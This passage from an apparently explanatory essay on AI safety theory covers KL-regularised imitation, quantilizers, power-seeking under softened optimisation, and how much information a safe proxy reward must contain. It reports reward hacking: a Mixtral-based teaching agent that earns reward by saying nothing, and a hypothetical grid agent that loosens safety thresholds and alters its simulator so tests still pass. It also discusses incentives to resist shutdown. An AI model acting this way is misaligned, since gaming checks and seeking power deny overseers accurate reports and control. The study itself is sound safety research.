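2. For every account of human behaviour, there is another that agrees with it until the event happens and then switches to pursuing the proxy reward.
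3. The data can't distinguish the two accounts, because the event has never happened.
4. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator still gives the second kind of account a relative weight of at least 2^−Δ.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can therefore adopt the reward-seeking policy for a KL cost of at most about 0.69Δ nats.

The agent incurs this KL divergence only once, however long it then pursues the reward. More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the KL budget. For the result to be dangerous, near-maximal reward must also require harmful behaviour, and the agent must be able to find the policy.

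Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this problem in the language model Mixtral. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but it had little effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger penalty prevented any learning. They therefore capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

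The agent learned to say nothing. When the student also says nothing, the empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty lines, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and to that of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low KL divergence per token therefore does not guarantee good behaviour if the total is large.

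The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) would have a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that an imitator readily continues simple patterns that people would break off. It doesn't show that reward-maximising plans are generally simple, and the harm in the experiment was minor.

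This argument is weaker against a density cap than against a KL budget. Suppose switching to a harmful plan takes 30 bits, so the imitator gives the plan a probability of about one in a billion. A KL budget of 4.6 nats allows a system to follow the plan about a quarter of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, applied to whole plans, also moves 4.6 nats from P but follows the harmful plan at most about one time in ten million. Applying the quantilizer at every step instead removes that protection, because the caps for each step multiply.

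Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible accounts of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three accounts give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities may then sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true account is in the set, any system within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the people themselves. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. A system limited in this way may also be unable to use good plans that no person would have thought of.

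### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a small budget?

Another criticism is that a quantilizer does about as well on any goal as a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. At q = one in a million, that is 20 bits. The equivalence holds up to a constant number of bits, and the argument has two directions:

- If a random strategy is equivalent to running a random program, any strategy that takes n bits to specify has a probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must therefore do at least as well as that strategy.
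- If a pseudo-random program lists strategies drawn from P, about one in 2^n will be in the top fraction 2^−n. An optimiser needs about n bits to give the position of one of them.

Critics conclude that anyone who doubts that restricting a superintelligent system's output would make it safe should doubt quantilizers too.

But the equivalence depends on P. If P imitates people, the optimiser can use the 20 bits only to choose among about a million samples of human-like behaviour, not to spell out a plan of its own. This is best-of-n with n equal to a million, and its density cap is also a million. The comparison therefore restates the quantilizer's guarantee in different units, and both versions are reassuring only when the bit count or the cap is small. A choice at q = 0.1 uses 3.3 bits, but a hundred such choices use 332, enough to specify an elaborate plan.

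### Softened rules can still favour power

A system with almost any goal may find it useful to stay switched on and keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli show that this tendency doesn't require maximisation. Their result compares two subsets, A and B, of a finite set C of available outcomes, and it has these conditions:

- B contains n copies of A. That is, there are n ways to swap outcomes, each of which turns A into a part of B and leaves the other copies alone.
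- None of the swaps changes C as a whole.
- The system uses Gibbs selection at any finite temperature, best-of-k or a quantilizer, in each case with a uniform base distribution over C.

For any utility function, if we reassign its values among the outcomes in every possible way, at least n times as many of the resulting functions make the system more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely to choose from A than from B.

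In their example, the game character Pac-Man can die immediately or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Survival contains two copies of death, because death's utility can be swapped with that of either fruit. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Under Gibbs selection at λ = 1, survival is more likely than death in four of the six, and the same is true for an agent that *minimises* utility.

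Raising the temperature strengthens the tendency towards survival here. At λ = 0.05, survival is more likely than death under all six assignments, including the two where death has the highest utility. The tendency comes from the base distribution, which is uniform over three outcomes. Two of them involve survival, so the system survives two thirds of the time at λ = 0.

That is also the best reply to the criticism, because a base distribution drawn from human behaviour removes the symmetry between outcomes that the proposition needs. If people resist being stopped in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. The reply is less reassuring about kinds of power that people often seek, such as money and influence. A count of utility functions is also not a probability, since developers don't choose goals by shuffling values among outcomes at random.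 Turner and Tadepalli add that their results are less worrying for systems whose goals redirect only their immediate actions and not final outcomes.

### When the proxy contains too little information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe to maximise. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and the number of simulation tests passed. The agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Random changes to the code would be unlikely to do either.

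Let v be the lowest acceptable average true reward. Let b be the average true reward from skilfully maximising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The theorem says that if maximising the proxy achieves at least v, the proxy must contain at least

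(1/p)·[v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

The theorem assumes that b is below v, that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Learning that one outcome is bad therefore reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real reward models do generalise between situations, though imperfectly, so the bound may greatly overstate what they need.

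The bound also depends heavily on its inputs. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which isn't prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For the first factor to reach terabytes, b would have to be extraordinarily small.

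The same paper shows that limited optimisation can help, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. The agent now uses Gibbs selection, starting from a uniform distribution over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any positive limit in bits, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero will improve average true value.

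The covariance identity makes this plausible, since even a slightly informative proxy can have a positive covariance with true value under P, in which case weak selection helps. But the theorem establishes only that some suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them, how large the gain is or whether a developer's existing proxy will work. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the designer keep correcting the proxy while the agent acts, so that the proxy needn't contain all the necessary information from the start.
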